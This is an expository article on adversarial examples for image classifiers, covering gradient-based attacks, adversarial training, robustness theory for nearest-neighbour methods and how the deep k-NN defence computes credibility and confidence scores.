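# Neighbourhood and geometric regularisation as a defence against adversarial examples, including deep k-nearest neighbours

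## Adversarial examples, representations and nearest neighbours

An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has added a small perturbation chosen to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but a network that had labelled the originals correctly labelled several of the altered versions "ostrich". Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits almost unreadable still left accuracy at 51%, while chosen perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

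Adversarial examples are still an unsolved problem. In 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used attack methods that had been public for years to fool commercial models that answer questions about pictures (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*).

One line of defence uses the intermediate vectors that a network computes between the pixels and the label. The distances between different pictures' vectors can be measured, so a defender may be able to detect a manipulated picture because its vectors have the wrong neighbours. Alternatively, training may arrange the vectors so that a small change to a picture cannot move its vectors far enough to change the label.

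### The attacker's problem

An input $x$ has true label $y$, and the model gives it the label $f(x)$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts $x'$ as an adversarial example if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, called the perturbation budget, and the model mislabels it, so that $f(x') \neq y$. This definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the true label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption an explicit condition by treating the human observer as a second classifier, whose label must stay the same while the model's label changes. In practice, nobody asks a person about every image, and the budget is used in place of human judgement.

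An attacker can look for such an input in two ways, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets side by side. With a fixed budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the number that training drives down; it is large when the network gives the right label little probability. Alternatively, the attacker fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that brings it about:

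$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Both versions also require the result to be a valid image. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label rather than just any.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. The two most important norms are the l2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A digital image normally stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every stored value at once by up to 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136.

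An l2 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker spread it over many pixels or concentrate it in a few. For an input with $d$ values, the l2 length of a change is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its l-infinity size. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses this relation to match budgets across the two norms. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a common set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 permits an l2 length of up to about 1.74. An l2 budget of 0.5 on the same pictures allows much less change overall, but it lets the attacker shift a single value by half its range.

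Notation varies between papers, so their budgets are easy to miscompare. Some papers write the budget 8/255 as 8 or 0.031. Some researchers, including Szegedy and colleagues, average the squared l2 change over the pixels before taking the root, which gives much smaller numbers. The usual budget also depends on the dataset. It is often 0.3 for MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 4/255.

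Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. The other approach, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is to prove a lower bound, which is sound but much harder.

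### Attacks that follow the gradient

The common attacks all rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute this gradient by backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

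$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

FGSM changes every input value by the full budget $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this crude step using a linear model. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the step shifts the model's output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

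A single step overshoots where the loss curves. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats the sign step with a small step size, one intensity level out of 255 in their experiments, and after each step clips every pixel back to within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point inside the budget and then repeat

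$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For l-infinity the projection is simple clipping; for l2 it shortens the perturbation to length $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses bunched closely together. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. That is an empirical conjecture about networks with usable gradients, and some defences remove exactly that condition.

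Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation. For a target label $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The term $g$ stays positive as long as some other class outscores the target. A search over the constant $c$ finds the value that gives a successful attack with the least distortion, and raising $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by a chosen margin. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $g$ and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, the one that earlier work had most often recommended. An attacker's choice of what to optimise can therefore matter as much as the amount of computing behind it.

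### Adversarial training

The standard baseline defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's optimisation problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of training images. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images PGD has just produced. As the weights change, the old adversarial examples become less effective, so the procedure makes new ones.

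The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM inputs, which reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to that attack and had no robustness against PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at 8/255, scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture scored 95.2% on clean images after normal training, about eight points higher. Robustness also required a larger network, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every input the same label.

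Adversarial training with PGD is still in use. For example, the four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were adversarially trained with three-step PGD.

### Representations, distances and votes

A neural network is a chain of functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last step turns the final scores into probabilities. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input, so each input has one representation per layer. The space of all such vectors is the latent space.

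Szegedy and colleagues gave a reason to treat a layer's activations as a single vector. They collected the images that most strongly activated one unit of a layer, then the images whose activations lay furthest along a random direction in the same space. Both sets looked equally coherent, which suggested that the information is in the space rather than in the individual units.

Two measures of distance are common. Euclidean distance is the l2 length of the difference between two vectors, $\|a-b\|_2$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

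$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

and cosine distance is one minus that. It ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions. If a method first scales every vector to length one, the two measures rank neighbours identically, since the squared Euclidean distance is then $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) needs only a distance and a stored set of labelled training points. For a new input, it finds the $k$ closest stored points and returns their most common label. With $k = 5$, three neighbours labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog" give "cat". This works badly on the raw pixels of photographs, because two views of the same object can have very different pixel values. One remedy is to take the vote in latent space. Deep k-NN, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), does this at every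 layer.

Computer-vision researchers had got used to treating Euclidean distance between a network's features as an approximation of how different two images look. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that adversarial examples contradict this, because two images that no person can tell apart end up in different classes in the network's representation. Anyone proposing a defence that relies on latent distances therefore has to show that those distances are harder to manipulate than the label was.

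### Three uses of the geometry

Some defences leave the trained network unchanged and, at prediction time, look up the training points nearest to the input in latent space. They use those neighbours' labels to replace the network's prediction or to flag it as doubtful. The defender has to keep the training data, or a sample of it, for the lookup.

Other defences act during training, mostly through regularisation, which here means adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

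$$\text{total loss} = L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, R(\theta, x, y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty $R$ counts relative to plain accuracy. In weight decay, a familiar example, $R$ is the sum of the squared weights. A defence that shapes the latent space bases $R$ on distances between representations. $R$ may increase when inputs that were neighbours in one layer move apart in the next, or when two classes lie too close together.

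A different penalty smooths the map from input to output by discouraging rapid changes in the output as the input moves. It often targets the Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Smoothing limits how far a small perturbation in any direction can move a representation, but it does not specify which points should be neighbours.

To defeat a neighbour check, an attacker must find a perturbation that fools the vote and sometimes the network's own output as well. A network with a reshaped latent space or a smoother map is still a single function with a gradient, and the defender hopes that every perturbation that fools it now exceeds the perturbation budget.

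### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and, for k-NN methods, the stored training points. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who understands it. Such attacks are needed mainly because of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist within the budget. A vote among neighbours may well cause masking, because the count stays constant as the input shifts and then jumps, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye,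 Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how to get round such steps by running the model unchanged but using a smooth approximation of the step to compute the gradient. They also listed symptoms of masking, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and an attack that falls short of 100% success even with an unlimited budget.

A defence may therefore achieve high robust accuracy only because the standard attacks did not suit it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded against it on every image. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at a single 2018 conference. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD-based adversarial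 training, one of the two that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

Defences have also failed after their own designers tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Most fell to the level of an undefended baseline. The attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own, and no single strategy worked on all thirteen.

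## Why the geometry of a representation can limit an attacker

A vote among neighbours in latent space limits an attacker only if small changes to the input move the representation only slightly. The Lipschitz constant bounds how far the representation can move for a given change in the input, and a defender can use it to calculate a radius around the input within which no attack can succeed.

### Latent margin and stretching

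Let $h$ be the map from an input to its representation, with Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

A 1-NN classifier gives $x$ the label of the stored point closest to $h(x)$. Let $a$ be the distance from $h(x)$ to the nearest stored point of $x$'s true class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest stored point of any other class. The difference $b-a$ is the latent margin, and the classifier is right whenever this margin is positive.

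An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input moves the representation by at most $L\|\delta\|$. By the triangle inequality, the old neighbour of the right class is then at most $a + L\|\delta\|$ away, and every point of another class is still at least $b - L\|\delta\|$ away. The label cannot change as long as the former is smaller than the latter, which means

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{b-a}{2L}$$

The denominator includes a 2 because a single movement can take the representation both away from the right class and towards a wrong one. With $a=2$, $b=5$ and $L=3$, the radius is $3/6 = 0.5$. A perturbation of length 0.4 moves the representation by at most 1.2, so the right class is at most 3.2 away and the wrong one at least 3.8. At length 0.5, both distances could be 3.5.

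Multiplying every latent vector by 10 increases the distances to $a=20$ and $b=50$, but it also raises $L$ to 30, so the radius is still $30/60 = 0.5$. A training method that rewards distance between classes must therefore also control stretching. Otherwise, a network can increase the distance simply by producing larger numbers, without increasing the radius.

The same argument works for larger votes. With two classes and an odd $k$, $a$ and $b$ become the distances to the $(k+1)/2$-th nearest stored point of each class. $L$ only has to hold near $x$, and it must use the same norm as the budget. The label is guaranteed not to change within the radius, but it may well survive larger perturbations because $L$ describes the worst direction.

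The distance between inputs of different classes limits the radius that any representation can guarantee. If a training input of another class lies at distance $s$ from $x$, its representation lies at most $Ls$ from $h(x)$, so $b \le Ls$ and the guaranteed radius is at most $s/2$. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the same constraint in terms of the Lipschitz constant, which must be large for any classifier that gets two very close training points of different classes right. A good representation can still bring an input closer to its own class, reducing $a$ without a matching rise in $L$.

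### How far apart image classes are

The size of $s$ for real images has to be measured. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. Two of the datasets are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. All distances are l-infinity, on the scale from 0 to 1.

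| Dataset | Closest pair of test and training image | Closest pair within the training set | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. In every row the gap is more than twice the budget, so an attacker who starts from one picture cannot get halfway to a picture of another class. The MNIST budget here is low, but the more common 0.3 is also less than half the gap of 0.737.

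Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If any two possible inputs of different classes lie at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can assign each input to the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest possible member. An unaltered input has distance 0 to its own class and at least $2r$ to the others. This is the margin inequality with $a=0$, $b=2r$ and $L=1$, so the label holds up to radius $r$. They concluded that networks lose accuracy when trained for robustness because of flaws in current training methods, not because of an inherent trade-off. The robust methods they tested produced the smoothest functions, but these were much less accurate on new images than on training images.

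The proof assumes knowledge of the whole class, but a real classifier has only a finite sample. In practice $a$ is the distance to the nearest training picture of the right class, and it is rarely close to 0. Photographs of two different dogs can differ as much in their pixels as photographs of a dog and a cat. The table therefore shows that $b$ is comfortably large, but not that $b-a$ is.

### When nearest neighbours are robust

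In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied how k-NN with two classes and Euclidean distance behaves as the training set grows without limit. Their measure, astuteness, is robust accuracy at radius $r$ against a perfect attacker.

The robustness of k-NN depends on $k$ and on how certain the labels are. Suppose $k$ is fixed, the inputs have a density, and the probability of each label varies continuously with the input. Wherever that probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the radius within which the k-NN prediction stays the same shrinks to zero as the training set grows. For example, if one label in ten is the less likely one, three given neighbours have a wrong majority with probability 2.8%. As training data are added, any small region around $x$ contains more separate groups of three, and the attacker needs only one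 with a wrong majority. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs does not reveal this problem, since 1-NN with the same noise still settles at 82%.

If $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn \log n}$, for $n$ training points with $d$ values each, the noise averages out in all neighbourhoods at once. The robustness of k-NN then approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label. For MNIST, however, with $d=784$ and $n=60{,}000$, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours even before any constant factor, far more than the roughly 6,000 training images of each digit.

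Wang and colleagues therefore proposed to keep $k=1$ and prune the training set. Their algorithm keeps every point whose label agrees with a clear majority of the surrounding points and whose neighbours within $r$ have the same confident label. It then adds as many other points as it can while keeping opposite labels apart. As the training set grows, this 1-NN becomes robust to nearly radius $r$ in dense regions where one label clearly dominates. In experiments, it beat ordinary 1-NN on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and a seven-dimensional abalone dataset. On MNIST ones and sevens, where 2,000 images had to cover 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse against small perturbations.

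The Bayes optimal classifier can be less robust than one that always gives the same label. This happens when the more probable label alternates in very narrow bands, so that the Bayes optimal classifier changes its answer within a short distance of every point. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) defined a different target, the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius $r$. Their adversarial pruning method approximates this classifier by keeping the largest subset of the training data in which points with different labels lie at least $2r$ apart. A standard matching algorithm finds this subset exactly when there are two classes. The exact problem is NP-hard for three or more, but an approximate solution still keeps the classes at least $2r$ apart.

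They also built an exact attack on 1-NN. Each stored point has a cell containing all inputs closer to it than to any other stored point. The cells have flat sides, so finding the closest point of a given cell is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. The attack does this for every cell with a different label and takes the nearest result. On MNIST ones and sevens, compressed to 25 dimensions, it needed an average l-infinity change of 0.070, while an older attack that moves the input straight towards opposite-labelled training points needed 0.161.

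Against the exact attack, adversarial pruning increased the average change needed to fool 1-NN on all nine datasets, by factors from 1.19 to 4.69. On the MNIST task the factor was 1.39, compared with 1.06 for the pruning method of Wang and colleagues. Adding adversarial examples to the stored points made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets. The datasets were all two-class problems, mostly with few dimensions.

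For larger $k$, the number of cells grows roughly as $n^k$, and Yang and colleagues searched only the cells of 50 nearby points. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues searched outwards from the input, cell by cell. For $k$ of 3, 5 and 7, they found average perturbations up to 25% smaller than the next best attack's. So even plain k-NN can appear more robust than it is when the attack's search is weak.

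In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved the guarantee that pruning had lacked. If two classes lie more than $2r$ apart, k-NN approaches perfect robust accuracy at any radius below $r$ as the training set grows, provided $k$ divided by the size of the set tends to zero, as it does for $k=1$. If the classes overlap, adversarial pruning followed by k-NN approaches the r-optimal classifier. The result for separated classes is consistent with the zero radius that Wang and colleagues derived for fixed $k$, because theirs concerns points where the label is uncertain, which it never is when the classes are separated.

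Separation does not protect every method. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes and takes a vote within each box. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example on a line, with one class between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives any data, so it keeps a default label. If that is the second class's label, the histogram is still perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 is 80%, because an attacker can push inputs just below 0.25 into the empty box. Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this failure because they label points in the gap according to the closest training data.

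### Directions off the data surface

These guarantees hold in the limit of infinite data and do not specify how much data a defender needs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, gave a condition for finite samples. They assumed each class lies on a smooth surface, or manifold, of low dimension $m$ inside the $d$-dimensional input space. For instance, pictures of one object under changing light and angle vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The difference $d-m$ is the codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface.

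A classifier can label every point on the data surface correctly and still misclassify points just beside it. To resist every perturbation up to $\epsilon$, it must be correct throughout a $d$-dimensional tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the surface. When the codimension is high, the attacker can move off the surface in many directions in which the training data provide no examples.

Let the class surfaces lie at least $2\rho$ apart, and let every point on a surface have a training point of its class within distance $\gamma$. Then 1-NN is correct in the whole tube if

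$$\gamma \le 2(\rho - \epsilon)$$

This is again the margin inequality, with $a \le \gamma$, $b \ge 2\rho$ and $L=1$. The required density depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of pixels.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared this with their model of adversarial training, a learner that guarantees the right label only inside balls of radius $\rho$ around the training points. This learner needs $\gamma \le \rho - \epsilon$, a sample twice as fine. For two parallel flat surfaces, they showed that it can need at least $2^{m/2}$ times as many training points, which is about a thousand times as many for $m=20$. The balls also miss most of the tube. For a flat two-dimensional surface and a grid of points whose balls just cover it, the balls fill at most $\pi/d$ of the tube of the same radius by their formula, or about 0.1% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

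The comparison is harsh on adversarial training because a real network does not behave arbitrarily outside the balls. The argument shows that fitting the balls is not sufficient, but leaves open how well a network generalises beyond them. The evidence for such accounts is also narrow. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this and related work used synthetic data and small image datasets in experiments.

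Robustness also depends on the choice of norm. For two concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the boundary most robust to l-infinity changes can be less robust to l2 changes by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. No single boundary is best for both norms, so a robustness radius guaranteed in one norm may not hold in another.

### Results against robustness in high dimension

Other theorems suggest that no classifier can be robust. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random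 starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that this follows from the error rate alone. If a model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives about 0.10. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever pole one picks. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator, and therefore almost to everything else.

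The bound does not limit a model with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly when given unlimited data and then had no adversarial examples. The bound also does not carry over directly to images. For MNIST, they constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59, while the average distance to an error was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. Image classifiers could therefore become much more robust before their error rate prevented further improvement.

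Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed any classifier and a wide range of data. Inputs fill a cube with sides from 0 to 1, and the density of class $c$ never exceeds $U_c$, where a uniform spread has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to class $c$, a random member of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within l2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

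$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compact a region can be. Any region that fills half of a high-dimensional cube is within a short distance of nearly every point in the other half. For a uniform class and $\epsilon=1$, the probability exceeds 99.9%, even though the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is about 55.

The result depends heavily on $U_c$. Suppose a class fills only a cube with half the side length. In 3,072 dimensions its density is $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no information until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18, far beyond a usual l2 budget of 0.5. If the class lies on a surface of lower dimension, its density has no upper limit and the theorem does not apply. For l-infinity budgets the result is weak even for a uniform class, since the formula is negative at 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues concluded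 that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not dimension as such.

Isoperimetric arguments can apply to the network as well as to the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses one to prove that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof covers only untrained networks, so it does not rule out a training method that removes the adversarial examples.

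A result by Amsaleg and colleagues from 2020 bears most directly on neighbour votes. It uses local intrinsic dimension, a number $\ell$ such that the count of data points within a small distance $r$ of a query grows like $r^\ell$. (Some defences use the same quantity as a detector.) Suppose an attacker wants to move a stored point from rank $k_x$ among the query's neighbours up to rank $k_t$. As Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, restates the result, the required movement, as a fraction of the point's distance from the query, is about

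$$1 - \left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell}$$

Making the 100th neighbour the nearest requires a movement of about 60% of its distance when $\ell=5$, but only 14% when $\ell=30$. Furon measured values of $\ell$ often above 30 in a standard image network's features for CIFAR and ImageNet pictures. Furon also corrected the theorem by showing that a movement of this size succeeds only with some probability. The corrected distribution closely matched measurements on six datasets, four of which had a billion points each.

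In such a neighbourhood all distances are nearly equal, so $b-a$ is small compared with $a$ if the classes are mixed. But the theorem does not take labels into account. If the nearest 100 points all belong to one class, reordering them does not change the vote. The theorem also concerns movement in the feature space, and an attacker who controls only pixels still has to produce that movement through the network.

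### Which assumptions separate the two sides

The favourable theorems assume a gap between the classes, unambiguous labels and a dense enough sample. The unfavourable ones assume that each class is spread widely through the space, that some errors remain, or that labels do not matter. Both sets of theorems can be true, as the example of the two spheres shows.

The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier robust to radius 0.15 exists, but 1-NN on the raw inputs will not produce one from 10,000 examples. Random directions in 500 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a point on the outer sphere is typically $\sqrt{1.3^2+1.3^2} \approx 1.84$ from a training point of its own class and $\sqrt{1.3^2+1^2} \approx 1.64$ from one on the inner sphere. Because the inner sphere's training points are nearer, 1-NN labels nearly everything "inner". If each input is instead represented only by its length,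 one class maps to 1 and the other to 1.3, and the map has Lipschitz constant 1. With a single stored example per class, $a=0$, $b=0.3$ and the guaranteed radius is 0.15, the most any classifier could achieve for both classes.

The right representation thus removes the need for a dense sample, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that finding it can be impossible with the data available. For any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate one. Yet every learning algorithm given that many examples averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, barely better than guessing. These problems are specially constructed, so the theorem does not establish that robustness is this hard to learn for photographs. But it means that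 the measured gap between image classes is not enough to show that robustness is learnable.

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes the existence of adversarial examples from an attacker's ability to reach them. Huang assigns each point on the data surface an "escape energy", the smallest perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary by a permitted path. The points with energy up to $\epsilon$ form the vulnerable set, and their share of the data measures the model's vulnerability. Whether a particular attack reaches the boundary also depends on the information available to it along the way. In gradient masking, for example, the attack fails even though the vulnerable set is large. In these terms, $(b-a)/(2L)$ is a lower bound on the escape energy of a correctly classified input, and it holds for every attack. Huang describes the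 theory's scope as structural rather than algorithmic and leaves the calculation of such bounds for particular models to further work.

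## How the deep k-NN classifier works and what its authors measured

Deep k-NN replaces a network's final decision with a vote among training points at every layer, and it returns two scores that a defender can use to reject doubtful inputs. It does not calculate a radius within which every attack must fail. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* presents the method as a defence against attacks and as a way to measure and explain a network's uncertainty.

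### The algorithm

Let the network have $l$ layers, and let $f_\lambda(x)$ be the representation of $x$ at layer $\lambda$. Before making any predictions, the defender runs the whole training set through the network and stores each layer's output with the labels. Papernot and McDaniel's networks for MNIST and SVHN had four layers, three convolutional and a last one that produces the ten class scores.

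For a new input $x$, the defender computes its representation at each layer $\lambda$ and finds the $k=75$ stored representations with the highest cosine similarity to it. The labels of these 75 training points form a list $\Omega_\lambda$, which can contain the same label many times.

Comparing $x$ with every stored vector would be slow, so the lookup uses locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns vectors to buckets so that similar vectors often share one. One such hash function rotates a vector at random and records which coordinate axis it then lies closest to. The search computes exact similarities only for training points that share a bucket with $x$ in at least one of several hash tables, so it can miss true neighbours.

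The next step measures how poorly the neighbours support each candidate label $j$. The nonconformity of $x$ with label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

With four layers and 75 neighbours per layer, it ranges from 0 to 300.

To judge whether a given count is unusual, the defender needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled images that played no part in training. Papernot and McDaniel took 750 images from the test sets of MNIST and SVHN and excluded them from the evaluation. They took 850 for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The defender computes $\alpha$ for each calibration image with its true label. The resulting list $A$ records how much disagreement is normal when the label is right. The empirical p-value of label $j$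 is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new input's:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

Deep k-NN predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility of the prediction. The confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

Since $p_j$ cannot increase as $\alpha(x,j)$ increases, the predicted label is the one with the most votes among all $l \times k$ neighbours. Calibration determines the two scores but affects the prediction only through ties. For example, if $\alpha(x,j)$ for every label $j$ is higher than the value for any calibration image, all the p-values are zero and the labels tie.

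### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten "3" and the four layers return the following neighbours. All the numbers are invented.

| Layer | Labelled 3 | Labelled 8 | Other labels | Disagree with 3 | Disagree with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 35 | 37 | 3 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 | 5 | 69 | 1 | 70 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 74 | 1 | 75 | 1 |
| Sum | 95 | 195 | 10 | 205 | 105 |

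The last two sums are the nonconformity scores, 205 for label 3 and 105 for label 8. If 15 of the 750 calibration scores are 105 or higher, label 8 has a p-value of $15/750 = 0.02$. If two of them are 205 or higher, label 3 has a p-value of $2/750 \approx 0.0027$. No other label has more than 10 votes, so none can have a higher p-value than label 3. The output is "8", with credibility 0.02 and confidence $1 - 0.0027 \approx 0.997$.

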